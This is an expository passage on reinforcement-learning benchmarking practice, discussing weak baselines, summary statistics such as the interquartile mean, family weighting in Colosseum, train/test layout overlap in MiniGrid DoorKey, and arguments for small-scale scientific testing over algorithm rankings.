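Weak baselines are probably the most common way in which tuning distorts a ranking. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce a well-known comparison on a simulated running robot, in which the algorithm SAC beat the older DDPG. They used thirty seeds instead of the original five. SAC did worse than published until they added 10,000 steps of random actions at the start, which was in some of the example code but not in the paper. They could match the narrow published spread only by keeping the best five of the thirty seeds, though this doesn't prove that the original researchers did so. Once they tuned DDPG, it was competitive with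 SAC, and probably better when neither agent had the random phase.

### Averages over unlike tasks

In the non-episodic communicating list, UCRL2 has a mean regret of 0.28 and Q-learning 0.38. Each agent has the lower regret in nine of the twenty environments, and they tie in the other two. Q-learning does better on all three MG-Rooms grids, and UCRL2 does better on both lakes. If the twenty environments were a random sample from a larger collection, the 95% interval for the difference in mean regret (Q-learning minus UCRL2) would run from about −0.12 to 0.31, so the list doesn't show which agent is better overall.

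PSRL's lead over Q-learning in the episodic lists is much clearer. PSRL has lower regret in 37 of the 40 environments and ties in the other three.

The mean also depends on how many environments come from each family. In Colosseum's list, MG-Empty supplies eight of the twenty non-episodic ergodic environments and five of the twenty communicating ones. Weighting the seven families equally lowers PSRL's regret in the ergodic list from 0.59 to 0.47 and shrinks Q-learning's lead over PSRL in the communicating list from 0.31 to 0.17. The order of the agents stays the same here, but nobody chose the number of environments per family to answer a question about agents.

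UCRL2's median regret in the communicating list is 0.03, against a mean of 0.28, because it solves most of the environments almost perfectly and fails badly on a few. Agarwal and colleagues object to the median because it can hide such failures. An agent could score zero on nearly half of the tasks without changing it. They recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarter of all runs and averages the rest, along with a plot of the share of runs that exceed each possible score. On Atari, the order of the algorithms changed with the choice of summary.

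The interquartile mean works less well within a single environment. In the MG-Empty grid where PSRL seems to have succeeded once in twenty runs, dropping the five best and five worst runs removes the only success and raises PSRL's regret from 0.95 to 1. Patterson and colleagues object that the interquartile mean would also hide disastrous runs, such as those in which some of their DQN agents learned to jump off the cliff in a grid world called Cliff World. They accept it for its original purpose, summarizing results across collections of environments where some tasks are trivial and others nearly impossible.

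### Layouts that training and test share

Colosseum scores an agent on the same environment it learns in, which suits regret as a measure. Many MiniGrid experiments instead train on randomly generated layouts and test on new seeds, which can reproduce layouts from training.

DoorKey's smallest board has three by three cells inside its outer wall. The dividing wall must occupy the middle column, so the agent and the key share the three cells on the left. With three possible positions for the door, three for the agent, two for the key and four headings, there are at most 72 layouts. Counting the same way gives at most 24,480 layouts for the 8×8 board and about 7 million for the 16×16 board.

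Suppose an agent trains for 100,000 episodes and all layouts are equally likely. On the smallest board, it will have seen every test layout many times. It will have seen about 98% of them on the 8×8 board and about 1.4% on the 16×16 board. The two smaller boards therefore test how well the agent remembers or reuses what it did on the same layout, and only the 16×16 board tests whether it can handle a layout it has never seen. A drop in score from 8×8 to 16×16 could come from longer routes, unfamiliar layouts, or both.

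To keep training and test layouts separate, an experimenter has to compare the layouts, not just their seeds. On the small boards, the practical way to do this is to reserve a whole category of layouts for testing, such as every layout with the door in the top row. It is also a mistake to train on a short fixed list of layouts and report only the score on that list, because that score doesn't measure how the agent performs on other boards.

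### Ranking or understanding

In a section entitled "Ranking algorithms (maybe don't)", Patterson and colleagues argue that nobody can define the space of problems to which a general ranking would apply, let alone sample it adequately. Explanations of why an algorithm fails carry over to new problems better than rankings do. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) raises the related question of what existing benchmarks represent and concludes that researchers have yet to answer it properly.

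A further objection, from Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) in *Position*, is that a rigorous benchmark often takes more computing than researchers have available. They propose supplementing benchmarks with what Patterson and colleagues call scientific testing, in which a researcher builds a small environment to find out why an algorithm behaves as it does. Patterson and colleagues compare running an under-powered benchmark to running an animal study with a single rat, when a laboratory that can afford only one should study something else.

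*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) also argues for shifting the emphasis from performance to understanding, and for stating more precisely how a benchmark corresponds to the mathematics. Colosseum does the latter better than most because it computes exact values for every environment, but its tables use "regret" for something other than the usual definition.

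Small tasks need much less compute. In *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020), Obando-Ceron and Castro argue that they can still yield scientific insight and let researchers without large budgets take part. Agarwal and colleagues cite the same paper when they report that five runs on each of 50-odd Atari games take more than 1,000 days of GPU time. In MDP Playground, by contrast, a DQN run took 35 seconds on a laptop core, so 100 seeds take about an hour.

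This is a strong argument for more seeds, and small environments make the statistics far easier to get right. But more seeds don't make a ranking more general. Running a hundred seeds on an 8×8 board gives a precise result for that board, and with enough runs even a negligible difference becomes statistically significant. Many small tasks together can also take a lot of processor time. Colosseum's benchmark has 10,400 runs, which could take up to 4,900 hours of processor time even with the limits. Letting PSRL finish in the 29 environments where it ran out of time could add about as much again.

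In Colosseum, Conserva and Rauber suggest that Q-learning does badly in the ergodic lists because p_rand sometimes replaces a good action with a terrible one. Q-learning then attributes the bad result to the action it chose, and needs many more samples to correct the error. The published scores seem consistent with this. If the results follow the order of the published list, Q-learning had a regret of 0.46 on a 10 by 10 SimpleGrid with p_rand at only 0.01, compared with 0.01 on a 25 by 25 SimpleGrid with p_rand at zero.

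Those two boards also differ in size and p_lazy, so the comparison doesn't prove the explanation. A direct test would run Q-learning on the larger board with p_rand at 0 and then at 0.01, using 100 seeds for each setting and changing nothing else.
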